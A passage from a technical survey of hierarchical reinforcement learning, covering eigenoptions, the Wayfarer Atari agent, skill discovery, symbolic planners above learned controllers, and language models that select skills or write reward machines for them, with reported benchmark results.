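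Whether this helps exploration depends on how many options the agent has. Machado and colleagues measured diffusion time, the average number of steps an agent needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another if it picks at random among its primitive actions and options. Adding options that led only to doorways increased diffusion time compared with primitive actions alone, much as such options had slowed Jong and colleagues' learning agents. Adding only the first few eigenoptions also increased it. With enough eigenoptions, diffusion time fell well below that baseline, because the options ended in many places and after different numbers of steps. Machado and colleagues leave the choice of how many to use to the designer.

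Their basic method needs the graph. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) removes that requirement with a table Ψ that the agent learns from experience. Ψ(s, j) is the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state j after starting in s. After a step from s to s′, the agent updates each entry in the row for s with a learning rate η:

$$\Psi(s,j)\leftarrow\Psi(s,j)+\eta\bigl[\mathbf 1(s=j)+\gamma\,\Psi(s',j)-\Psi(s,j)\bigr]$$

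An agent can learn the successor representation, a table of expected discounted future visits to each state, much as it would learn a value function. For the entries that count visits to state j, it replaces the reward with a 1 whenever it is in state j. Apart from a known rescaling, the table has the same eigenvectors as the normalised Laplacian, so the agent can compute eigenoptions without constructing the state graph.

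### Wayfarer: discovered options in video games

A table with an entry for every pair of states is useless in a video game, where the agent sees images and hardly ever sees the same one twice. Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors, but they usually learn from data already collected across the whole environment. Collecting that data requires good exploration, which is the hardest part of such tasks. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) avoids this requirement with an agent called Wayfarer, which learns the eigenvectors, the options and the task together. It begins by acting at random, derives rough options from the little it has seen, uses them to get further, and improves them with what it finds.

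Wayfarer has three neural networks, which learn from the same store of past experience:

- The representation network turns each image into six numbers, which approximate the six smoothest eigenvectors. Researchers call them eigenfunctions when they apply to images instead of a list of states.
- The skill network learns two options for each eigenfunction except the constant one. One earns reward for raising its value and the other for lowering it, which makes ten options.
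- The main network learns from the game's reward and chooses among the ten options and the 18 primitive actions.

The representation network trains on pairs of images from nearby moments of play. It tries to give both images similar numbers, which alone would lead it to give every image the same ones. Lintunen and Machado therefore also require the six eigenfunctions to be uncorrelated and to have a fixed size. In symbols, the network minimises

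$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}\langle u_i,Lu_i\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle u_j,u_k\rangle=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }j=k\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where u_i is the i-th eigenfunction. The first part is the same sum of squared differences as in the triangles.

Slow changes in an image may have nothing to do with the agent. A countdown timer changes slowly, and an option rewarded for "moving" the timer would earn its reward for doing nothing. In the game Freeway, where a player crosses a road between moving cars, the smoothest eigenfunction tracked the two slowest cars when Lintunen and Machado trained it directly on the images. To filter out such features, they also train the representation network to predict, from two images some steps apart, which action the agent took just after the first. Cars and timers don't help with this prediction, so the network learns to focus on what the agent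 controls. With this added training, the eigenfunction in Freeway followed the player's position on the road.

An eigenoption in the four-room grid ends at the peak of its eigenvector, which is hard to locate when the values are approximate. Wayfarer's options end with a probability of 0.2 at each step, so they last five steps on average, and the main network then chooses again. The options also change throughout training because the eigenfunctions do, so an option that once led to a key may later lead somewhere else.

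Lintunen and Machado deal with this by also training the main network on the primitive actions taken during options. The agent records its choice of option at the first step and the primitive action taken at each later step, so the main network learns which primitive actions led to the reward. In a run of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the main network strongly preferred options in rooms it had just discovered and shifted to primitive actions as the rooms became familiar. An agent trained this way can end up with a mostly flat policy, which avoids the permanent loss that Fruit and Lazaric found when a fixed set of options excludes the best policy.

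### What the options added to the score

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games that earlier researchers had grouped together because progress on them had been slow. They used the same settings for every game, with five runs of 200 million frames each, and averaged the score over the last tenth of training. They compared it with Rainbow and IQN, two improved versions of DQN whose components Wayfarer uses, and with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, practises in it and plays several copies of the game at once. A human-normalised score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human reference player. The table shows these scores for six of the games, worked out from the average results that Lintunen and Machado list, with the mean and median over all ten:

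| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Venture | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.36 |
| Beam Rider | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.13 | 0.28 |
| Solaris | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Skiing | 0.19 | 0.10 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| Mean of all ten games | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Median of all ten games | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

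Wayfarer's advantage over Rainbow and IQN comes from Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where rewards are rare and an agent has to travel a long way to find them. It did much worse than both on Beam Rider, a shooting game, and worse than random play on Skiing, so the three agents' mean scores are close. Their medians differ more, but Wayfarer's median is the midpoint between its scores on Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, two of the games where it gained most. The comparison may still understate Wayfarer's lead, because the published runs of Rainbow and IQN used easier versions of the games. For example, Wayfarer's games sometimes repeated its previous action at random, unlike theirs.

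None of the agents scored above zero in Pitfall!, a game with jungle hazards and long distances between treasures. But a fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had learned options that crossed a deadly puddle, jumped over holes and travelled underground. In Private Eye, a single option reached a gun that the player needs. Reaching it takes about 600 correct primitive actions. Lintunen and Machado observed these behaviours by letting the options run without ending. In normal play, the main network would have had to choose the same option many times in a row to produce them.

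To measure the options' contribution, they also trained Wayfarer without any, after retuning its exploration. This comparison used three runs of 100 million frames on each game. With options, the median score was 2.51 times as high and the mean 1.21 times as high. Training the eigenfunctions without the controllability filter also lowered the scores.

In another version, the agent used options only to explore and never learned their values. It did about as well in the games that are hardest to explore, which fits Nachum and colleagues' 2019 finding that exploration explains most of the benefit of hierarchy. But it did worse overall, which Lintunen and Machado see as evidence that options also help with credit assignment. However, this version also explored differently, by making random choices at a set rate instead of adding noise to its value estimates. When both agents explored by making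 random choices, learning the options' values seemed to help only slightly. The evidence that options improve exploration is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help with credit assignment.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Other methods ask for skills that differ from each other and do not look for regions at all. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", the agent picks a skill z at random and acts according to it, while a classifier tries to guess the skill from the states the agent visits. Klissarov and colleagues give the intrinsic reward as

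$$r^{z}(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the right skill and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill in the first place. With ten equally likely skills, a classifier that is 90% sure of the right one gives a reward of log 9, about 2.2, and one that can only guess gives 0. The agent also receives a bonus for varied actions.

This reward doesn't require the agent to go far. Ten slightly different ways of lying on the floor could earn a high reward, as long as the classifier could distinguish them. METRA, a later method, bases its skills on how many steps apart states are, which brings it closer to the Laplacian. It has learned to control walking robots from images. In experiments with hierarchies, METRA first learns its skills without any task, and a high-level policy then learns to choose among them. Lintunen and Machado contrast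 this with Wayfarer, where the task influences what the agent sees while it is still learning its options.

### A learned task graph against an expert's

Eigenoptions and diverse skills form a flat list that doesn't specify which sub-task may call which. Several programs now generate the kind of task graph that a programmer had to supply in Dietterich's method. One of them, HierGen, uses recordings of successful attempts at a task to identify which parts of the state each action checks or changes. From this it derives the sub-tasks, what each one may call, and which parts of the state each can ignore.

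Winder, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks*, compared HierGen's task graphs with ones written by experts. They ran both in a system called PALM, which learns a separate model of each sub-task's effects and rewards and uses it to plan. Each sub-task has distinct tests for success and failure, so its parent task can replan when the sub-task fails.

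They first tested their method on the Fickle Taxi task, using Dietterich's own task graph as the expert's. With one passenger, the learned graph reached about the same final performance with a fraction of the experience. It also needed less experience on a 20-by-20 grid. But with two passengers, the expert's graph earned more reward, and the gap widened with three and four. In the learned graph, the top-level task made the decision to put a passenger down, so it had to deal with every passenger at once. Dietterich's graph divided the trip into Get and Put, so its top level had less to keep track of.

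The second task was Cleanup, in which a robot pushes and pulls blocks into rooms of the matching colour. Winder and colleagues wrote an expert graph with one sub-task for going to a block and another for moving it to a room. HierGen produced no sub-tasks at all here, just a root that called the primitive actions directly. They tried four versions of Cleanup, on grids from 5-by-5 to 7-by-7 with one or two blocks, and the results came out in the same order each time:

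| Method, from fastest to slowest learning | Who supplied the task graph |
|---|---|
| PALM with the amended graph | Experts, after seeing the results of the other two graphs |
| PALM with the learned graph | HierGen, with no sub-tasks |
| Flat Q-learning | Nobody |
| PALM with the original expert graph | Experts |

The experts' first hierarchy did worse than no hierarchy, even though its division of the task sounds sensible. After watching it and the learned graph, Winder and colleagues wrote the amended version. This version wraps each primitive action in its own small sub-task, which depends only on where the robot would end up relative to its present position. It also adds a sub-task for turning to look in a direction. The agent then ignores everything irrelevant and never plans an illegal move. As in Dietterich's taxi, much of the benefit seems to come from the information each sub-task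 can ignore.

Winder and colleagues reasonably present this as a case of people and a learning algorithm designing a solution together. But HierGen contributed a flat graph, so the Cleanup result is weak evidence for discovered sub-tasks. It is better evidence that a poor division into sub-tasks slows learning and that planning with a learned model speeds it up. The agents differed in how fast they learned, but typically ended up needing about the same number of steps per episode. HierGen also failed predictably when the recordings came from Cleanup tasks with different colours or door positions. It could find no common structure and always returned a flat graph.

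### Cutting recordings into skills

HierGen needs recordings that list the state variables and actions, while HiSD, the method in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), starts from images alone. HiSD first cuts each recording into segments and gives each segment one of K skill labels, with a penalty for switching labels too quickly. The user has to choose K.

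HiSD then builds a hierarchy by compressing the sequence of labels with an algorithm called Sequitur. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols appears a second time, Sequitur replaces both copies with a new symbol, and it removes any new symbol that is used only once. If two recordings both contain "wood, table, pickaxe", Sequitur first creates a symbol for "wood, table". Because "pickaxe" follows this symbol both times, Sequitur ends up with a single symbol for all three steps. That symbol is a sub-task whose children are the three skills. A marker between recordings prevents a sub-task from spanning two recordings.

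Harvey and colleagues had 500 recordings for each task. Some came from a simplified version of Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where a planning program played almost perfectly. Others came from Minecraft itself, where a trained agent wandered and made mistakes. To judge the results, they wrote programs that label each moment from changes in the player's inventory and logs of what the player did. Two earlier methods, OMPN and CompILE, received the players' actions and the correct order of sub-tasks as well, which HiSD did not. The table shows how far the discovered segments overlapped with the programmed labels, and how many different trees each set of recordings produced:

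| Recordings | Overlap, HiSD | Overlap, OMPN | Overlap, CompILE | Trees from programmed labels | Trees from HiSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone, in any order | 63% | 75% | 76% | 9 | 9 |
| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 66% | 30% | 45% | 1 | 36 |
| Stone pickaxe, varying order | 59% | 27% | 32% | 7 | 47 |
| Mixed goals | 62% | 49% | 56% | 5 | 13 |
| Minecraft, 14 kinds of skill | 38% | 14% | 6% | 151 | 500 |
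| Minecraft, 44 kinds of skill | 31% | 14% | 6% | 293 | 500 |

HiSD did better than the other two on every task except the easiest. But in Minecraft it produced a different tree for every recording, because Sequitur treats two sequences as different even if only one label differs. Sequitur also produced the trees in the programmed column, using the programmed labels. These trees show what HiSD would have found with perfect segments, which may not be the hierarchy a designer would draw.

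The choice of K also affects the overlap. In a single run on the fixed-order pickaxe recordings, which contain five skills, the overlap was 40% with K = 4, 78% with K = 5, 47% with K = 6 and 76% with K = 7. Harvey and colleagues gave all three methods the correct number of skills in the main comparison.

They then tested whether an agent could learn using the discovered hierarchy. They trained a policy for each skill to imitate the recordings, which at this stage had to include the players' actions, and a high-level policy learned when to use the skills and the sub-tasks built from them. In Craftax, the agent received a reward of 1 for making a wooden pickaxe, a step towards the stone pickaxe in the recordings. With all 500 recordings, the final reward averaged 0.97 over ten runs for the discovered hierarchy and 0.99 for the hierarchy from the programmed labels. The discovered skills without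 any hierarchy also ended at 0.97, but took longer to get there. With 200 recordings, the discovered hierarchy fell to 0.11 and the programmed one to 0.78. An agent limited to primitive actions never solved the task.

In Minecraft, where the agent had to collect a log, the discovered hierarchy succeeded about half the time and did better than the discovered skills on their own. The agents that used the programmed labels succeeded every time.

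## A symbolic planner above learned controllers

HierGen and HiSD infer a hierarchy from recordings. Planner hybrids instead use rules that a person writes for a symbolic planner, and reinforcement learning is usually used only to learn the behaviour within each step. An early example is PLANQ, which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (2018) describes as a planner placed above a set of Q-learning agents, one for each high-level action.

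### Operators, preconditions and effects

The person first chooses a vocabulary of facts, which are statements such as "the taxi is at R" or "the passenger is aboard". A symbolic state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The person then writes operators, which are the named steps available to the planner. An operator's preconditions say which facts must be true or false before it can start, and its effects are the facts it changes. Researchers often write all this in a planning language called PDDL. *Creativity of AI* (2021) gives the rule for the next symbolic state:

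$$s'=(s\setminus \mathit{eff}^{-})\cup \mathit{eff}^{+}$$

Here eff⁻ contains the facts the operator makes false, and eff⁺ contains the facts it makes true. The planner applies this rule to one operator after another, without acting in the environment, until it finds a sequence that makes the goal facts true.

A labelling function determines which facts are true in a given image or set of measurements. This makes each operator an option that starts where its preconditions hold and ends where its effects hold. The agent trains a controller for each option, with an intrinsic reward for bringing about the effects. It also records how often the controller succeeds, and the planner penalizes low success rates in its next search.

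A MAXQ programmer also decides when each sub-task ends. Symbolic operators add a prediction of what will be true after the sub-task ends, so the planner can work out an order of sub-tasks that a MAXQ agent would have to learn by trial and error.

### One cycle with a refuelling taxi

Take Dietterich's taxi with a fuel tank, with numbers invented for illustration. The taxi is one square from R, where a passenger is waiting to go to B, seven moves from R. A filling station lies four moves from R and five from B. The tank holds 12 units, but only 6 are left. The person writes four operators:

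| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from *x* to *y* | Taxi at *x* | Taxi at *y* | Taxi at *x* |
| Pick up at *x* | Taxi and passenger at *x* | Passenger aboard | Passenger at *x* |
| Fill up | Taxi at the station | Refuelled | – |
| Put down at *x* | Taxi at *x*, passenger aboard, *x* is the destination | Delivered | Passenger aboard |

Driving has no precondition about fuel, because the amount needed depends on the trip and the facts do not include quantities. One cycle then runs as follows:

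1. The planner looks for a sequence that makes "Delivered" true. The shortest is to drive to R, pick up, drive to B and put down.
2. The agent trains a controller for each of the four steps.
3. The taxi reaches R with 5 units left, so the tank is empty two squares before B, however well the controller drives. The attempt earns −27, from seven actions at −1 each and the penalty of −20. Driving from R to B without refuelling has a success rate of 0%.
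4. The agent gives that operator a value of −100 in symbolic states where "Refuelled" is false.
5. The planner searches again. The best plan now goes from R to the station, fills up there and continues to B. It takes ten moves and three other actions, for a total of −13 + 20 = 7. Filling up before collecting the passenger would take 14 moves and earn 3.

In Dietterich's work, the programmer had to assign the fuel penalty to Root by hand. Here the success rate determines the assignment automatically, but only because "Refuelled" lets the planner keep separate costs for driving before and after stopping at the station.

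### SDRL on Montezuma's Revenge

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, built this loop from three parts: a planner, a controller that trains a deep Q-network for each sub-task, and a meta-controller that learns how much each sub-task is worth to a plan. The meta-controller's reward for choosing sub-task *g* in symbolic state *s* is

$$r_e(s,g)=\begin{cases}-\psi & \text{if }\epsilon<0.9\\ r(s,g) & \text{if }\epsilon\ge 0.9\end{cases}$$

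where ε is the controller's success rate over the last 100 episodes, ψ is a large penalty, and r(s, g) is the reward the sub-task earns. The planner adds up the learned values of a plan's steps and searches for a plan with a higher total than the last one. Untried steps start with an optimistic value, so the planner explores them. The search stops when no better plan exists. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final plan is then the best symbolic plan, provided the meta-controller's values have converged.

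SDRL's planner has no fixed goal and instead looks for a plan that beats its last one. The SDRL paper tests this on a taxi task with a coupon worth 10 and a delivery reward that started at 50 and fell by 5 at each of nine changes. Late in the sequence, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. SDRL switched to that policy, but its predecessor, *PEORL* (2018), kept delivering because its hand-written goal included delivery.

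In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down to a key, worth 100 points, then return and open a door, worth another 300, which takes more than 200 primitive actions. Lyu and colleagues named six locations and wrote rules that produced 13 sub-tasks, such as going from the lower left ladder to the key. They also wrote the program that recognises the player, skull, ladders and platforms in the image. Averaged over ten runs, the agent first found a plan for getting the key after about 0.5 million samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. A hierarchical deep Q-network whose sub-tasks were tied to single objects could not reliably reach 400 points after 2.5 million samples.

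The final plan used seven sub-tasks. The controllers also learned three that the planner did not need, and never learned three more. Both systems received hand-made sub-tasks, so the comparison is mainly about how to define them. It also covers only one room, whereas Wayfarer's score in the previous section came from the whole game without a list of locations.

### Plans as instructions and tasks as automata

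A planner can also turn a person's request into training signals. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Illanes, Yan and colleagues let the user state a task as a set of facts to make true. Their system derives the reward from those facts and uses a plan to guide a hierarchical learner. It came close to the best policy much faster than standard flat and hierarchical methods, and its skills carried over to other tasks in the same environment. An earlier version of this work, *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), included the task of visiting four locations in an office in any order. An ordinary plan picks one of the 24 orders without knowing the distances, but a partial-order plan, which orders steps only where one must precede another, can leave that choice to learning.

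Reward machines describe the stages of a task instead of the effects of actions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as a finite automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. At each step, a labelling function reports which events have occurred, and the machine changes state and determines the reward. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking any decorations:

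- In u₀, the agent has no coffee. Reaching a coffee machine moves the automaton to u₁.
- In u₁, reaching the office ends the task with a reward of 1.
- In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

Entering the office earns a reward only if the agent already has coffee, and its position alone does not indicate whether it does. The policy therefore takes both the position and the automaton's state as input. A finite automaton can describe loops, conditions and sequences, but cannot count without limit.

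Toro Icarte and colleagues show how to turn each transition between the automaton's states into an option, with a bonus for causing that transition and a penalty for causing a different one. A high-level policy then chooses among these options, for example deciding whether to fetch coffee or mail first. The options have the same weakness as Dietterich's Exit sub-task, because the coffee option goes to the nearest machine even when using another would shorten the whole trip.

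The same automaton can help a learner that has no options. After every step, the learner computes what would have happened in each of the automaton's states and learns from all the results. If it reaches the office without coffee, it still learns how to make a delivery. With a table of values and enough exploration, this method converges to the best policy, so a designer's description of a task's stages does not have to limit the agent.

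### A roadmap above a robot's controller

A planner for a robot crossing a building can use places instead of written facts. In *PRM-RL*, Faust, Ramirez and colleagues (2017) trained a controller in a small simulated space to drive a wheeled robot to a nearby point, using noisy laser distance measurements. They then scattered points over the map of a new building. For each pair of points up to 10 metres apart, they ran the controller 20 times in simulation and linked the points if it succeeded often enough. A planner searches this roadmap for the shortest route and gives the controller one point at a time.

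Each link acts as an operator whose precondition is being at one point and whose effect is being at another. The planner receives only links that the controller has already completed in simulation, and no one writes them by hand.

Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, improved the controller and tested the system in three simulated buildings, on trips of up to 100 metres. With the denser of two roadmaps, it succeeded 91.7% of the time. The controller alone had no map and, unsurprisingly, succeeded only 8.5% of the time. A conventional obstacle-avoidance program following a roadmap of straight lines, which is a more informative comparison, succeeded 40.1% of the time. On real robots at three sites, PRM-RL succeeded in 85.8% of runs, the longest of which covered 221.3 metres.

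Small failure rates add up over a long route. Francis and colleagues estimate a link's true success rate from *n_s* successes in *n* trials as

$$\frac{n_s+1}{n+2}$$

A link that succeeded in all 20 trials therefore has an estimated success rate of about 95%. Over a typical route of 10.25 points, that gives a 62% chance of completing the trip. With a 90% threshold for each link, the chance falls to 22%. Requiring success in every trial also meant that building the roadmaps took less computation, because the program could reject a link after its first failure.

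### Where planner and controller come apart

These hybrids fail if the planner's description leaves out something that matters, such as a fact needed to express the goal. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a test on 134 simulated household tasks in which the written operators lacked the goal facts for cleaning, cooling or heating an object. The planner solved none of the 75 tasks that required one of these facts and all 59 of the others.

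A missing fact can also leave a problem solvable but produce a bad plan. If the person omits "Refuelled" from the taxi's vocabulary, the planner has only one success rate for driving from R to B. If half of all trips start with enough fuel, that rate is 50%, which is below SDRL's threshold, so the planner avoids the direct route even when the tank is full. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) points out that repairing a plan helps when only the plan is wrong, and helps less when the description of the problem is incomplete. An incomplete description can even improve a method's results on some tests. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), one method did well at recognising impossible tasks because it lacked the operators needed to chain complex actions.

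Sometimes the facts are adequate but no controller can carry out an operator. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a condition called the downward refinement property, under which every solution to the symbolic problem can become a solution in the environment. The taxi's first plan violates it. SDRL discovers such violations by trying the sub-tasks, but a low success rate could mean either that a sub-task is impossible or that the network has failed to learn it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the controller for reaching the left of the skull got to 90% success and then fell back to zero because its training was unstable. *ELEVATE* (2026) responds to repeated failure by training a new controller and adding it to the planner's library, so the set of operators can grow.

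Failures are hardest to detect when a controller achieves its effect but leaves the next controller in a bad starting state. In the 2017 experiments, Faust and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the links on each route and expected 90% to 95% of trips to succeed, but only 38% to 56% did. One cause was that the robot was still moving when the planner switched to the next point, and the planner's description recorded its position but not its speed. They also tested a drone carrying a hanging load, whose controller had to bring it to rest at every point, and this kind of failure did not occur.

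The system in *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) checks the symbolic state after every skill to decide whether to replan, and learns recovery skills from failures. This check cannot detect problems that the symbolic vocabulary does not describe. Francis and colleagues' planner does not replan, so a collision or timeout on any link ends the trip. Its success rate fell to 53.1% with 40 simulated pedestrians in the building.

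### Learning the upper level

Some systems learn the operators. The method in *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) infers preconditions and effects from successful demonstrations and from random actions that provide examples of failure. It still needs a function that translates measurements into facts.

Chen and colleagues keep the operators and learn a policy to replace the planner's search. Their system, BISON, receives the facts, the operators, a labelling function and demonstrations, each paired with a goal. A person can write the facts and operators, or a vision-language model can propose them. BISON converts each demonstration into a sequence of operators and works backwards from the goal. For an operator *a* with a single possible outcome, the facts needed before it are

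$$\mathrm{regr}(g,a)=(g\setminus \mathit{add}(a))\cup \mathit{pre}(a)$$

where *g* is the set of facts needed afterwards, add(a) the facts that *a* makes true and pre(a) its preconditions. Suppose the goal is a cup on a shelf, and the robot picked the cup up from a table:

1. Before placing the cup, the robot must be at the shelf and holding it.
2. Before moving to the shelf, it must be at the table and holding the cup.
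3. Before picking up the cup, it must be at the table with the cup there and its hand free.

BISON then replaces "cup", "shelf" and "table" with variables, so step 1 becomes a rule that applies to any object. If *x* belongs at *l*, and the robot is at *l* and holding *x*, the robot places *x* there. When several rules apply, the robot follows the one closest to the goal.

A neural network learns the movements by imitating the demonstrations, so neither level uses reinforcement learning. In eight simulated settings, Chen and colleagues trained BISON on problems with three objects and tested it with one to ten. It succeeded 79% of the time on average. In the two settings where some facts were initially unknown, it succeeded about 65% of the time, while versions that used a planner solved none. Most of BISON's remaining failures seem to come from the movements. The rules alone could solve problems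 with 10,000 blocks in seconds. The rules' guarantee for larger problems holds only if the robot can achieve the parts of the goal in any order.

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *DHP*, use no written facts at all. Their agent receives images of the start and the goal, and a manager proposes a state between them. It then splits each half in the same way, which produces a tree of shorter trips. A worker tries each trip for a fixed number of steps inside a learned model of the environment. If it ends close enough to the target, the trip counts as reachable, earns a reward of 1 and needs no further splitting. The return for splitting trip *i* is

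$$G_i=\min\bigl(R_{2i+1}+\gamma G_{2i+1},\;R_{2i+2}+\gamma G_{2i+2}\bigr)$$

where R is the reward for each half and G the return from splitting it further. If both halves are reachable, the return is 1. If one half needs another split before its parts are reachable, the return is γ, so shorter plans score higher. Taking the sum instead would let the manager cheat by proposing the starting state as the halfway point. One half would be trivially reachable and earn a reward, and the other would be the original problem.

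In a maze of 25 rooms, the agent reached the goal 99% of the time, taking 71 steps on average. The best earlier method, which learned distances between states, reached it 82% of the time and took 158 steps. The earlier figures come from another paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. But Sharma and colleagues' own system also performed poorly when they gave it a distance-based reward.

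| System | Supplied before training | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Facts, operators, object recognition | Controllers and the value of each operator |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | Automaton and labelling function | Option policies and the choice among them |
| Francis and colleagues | Map, spacing of points, success threshold for links | Controller; simulation determines the links |
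| Chen and colleagues | Facts, operators, labelling function, demonstrations | High-level rules and movements |
| Sharma and colleagues | Steps per sub-goal, closeness threshold, tree depth, form of the exploration reward | Sub-goals, worker and model of the environment |

Sharma and colleagues' method requires the least knowledge of the task, but a user must show the agent an image of the goal. With BISON, a user can instead ask for ten objects to be put in ten places by listing ten facts, even if no demonstration included that many objects.

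## Sub-tasks written by language models

The planners in the previous section need a designer to write each sub-task with its preconditions and effects. A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and its training text includes many descriptions of how people break up a job such as clearing a table or playing a well-known game. It can therefore draft part of what a designer would otherwise write. Researchers have used language models to choose among a robot's existing skills, to write the rewards and code that define new skills, and to write operators for a planner. A separate method usually trains the controllers, because language models have done badly when they chose every primitive action.

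### Choosing among existing skills

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early system of this kind, called SayCan, for a one-armed robot on wheels in an office kitchen. Its skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge", came from a set of 551 that people had defined. Each skill has a short description, a learned policy and a learned value function. The training reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so without discounting, the value of a skill in some state is its probability of succeeding from there. SayCan then picks

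$$\text{next skill}=\arg\max_{k}\;p(\ell_k\mid i)\;p(c_k\mid s,\ell_k)$$

Here ℓ_k is the description of skill *k*, *i* is the user's instruction, *s* is the state and c_k means that the skill succeeds. The language model supplies the first factor, which is how likely the description is as the next step of a plan, and the value function supplies the second.

Suppose a user asks for an apple while the robot is in an empty corridor. With invented numbers, the language model scores "pick up the apple" 0.5 and "find an apple" 0.3. The value functions score them 0.05 and 0.9, since there is no apple to pick up. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple. SayCan adds that step to the plan and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" scores highest. Because the language model only scores skills on the list, SayCan cannot plan a step the robot has no skill for, such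 as vacuuming up a spill when it has no vacuum cleaner.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, and three people judged each plan and each attempt. In the replica kitchen where the robot had trained, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, planning success in the replica fell from 84% to 67%. It fell most, from 64% to 18%, on instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room.

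In SayCan, the language model caused about two thirds of the errors, for example by stopping after the robot had fetched one of two objects. Replacing it with a weaker model and keeping the same skills cut the share of completed instructions from 74% to 61%. The lower-level skills can also limit performance. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test instructions correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

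SayCan automates only the choice among sub-tasks. People still define the skills, judge whether training attempts succeeded, and write example plans for the language model to follow.

### Writing the rewards and code that define skills

In Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), *MaestroMotif*, people name and describe the skills, and language models turn the descriptions into options. The test was NetHack. The researchers chose five skills: exploring a level, finding the stairs down, finding the stairs up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to find out whether items are cursed. Their system then works in four steps:

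1. A language model reads pairs of game situations and picks the one that better fits the skill. A small network learns a reward *r* that reproduces these choices.
2. A larger language model writes code for when each skill may start and when it must stop, following a person's description.
3. The same model writes code that switches between the skills during training, also from a description.
4. Reinforcement learning trains each skill on its own reward, without using the game's score.

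The reward network assumes that the language model prefers situation *a* to situation *b* with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

so a reward one point higher corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. After training, a user describes a task in words. The larger language model writes and tests a program that calls the skills in a suitable order, and the agent runs it with no further training.

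The agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 46% of attempts, the Delphi in 29% and Minetown in 7.2%. Agents trained separately for each destination, with a reward derived from a language model's judgements, reached them in 9%, 2% and 0% of attempts. A language model that chose the primitive actions itself reached them in 0.1%, 0% and 0%. These results partly reflect the human contribution, because the same researchers chose both the skills and the test tasks. The tasks consist largely of finding stairs, and some of the skills were designed for that.

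The order of training also mattered. When each skill trained in separate episodes, most failed to improve even on their own rewards. An agent that can't yet explore or find stairs seldom meets a shopkeeper, so it gets little practice at trading. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the five skills limit what the agent can do, since some tasks may need behaviour that no combination of them produces. A person therefore has to anticipate the tasks when choosing the skills, and check that the generated code starts and stops them sensibly.

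In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model also writes the list of sub-tasks. Given a text description of the task and an image of the environment, it writes a reward machine, the kind of automaton described in the previous section, along with code that detects the machine's events and a sentence describing each stage. A second model criticises the draft, and the first revises it over several rounds. During training, the agent earns extra reward for moving between stages. Its single policy receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's sentence, so stages with similar wording, such as picking up a blue key and picking up a red one, can share behaviour.

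In one grid task, the agent must find a key to a room that contains the key to another room. The agent earned nearly the maximum reward on this task and two others of similar difficulty, averaged over three runs. The same learning algorithm made no progress without the reward machine, even with a curiosity bonus. In a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, where the environment rewarded only the final diamond, the agent consistently learned to gather wood, stone, iron and diamond in turn. A standard flat agent barely progressed.

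People had to correct some of the machines:

- In one key task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up.
- In a task with a corridor of rooms, the machine gave too few rewards along the way, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- In tasks for a robot arm, the agent learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person changed the size of the rewards.

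Dietterich warned about similar mistakes by human programmers. No corrections were needed in the three-dimensional world, which Creus Castanver and colleagues attribute to the model's prior knowledge of such games. No person corrected the machines for a further 1,000 small tasks either, but another language model checked them.

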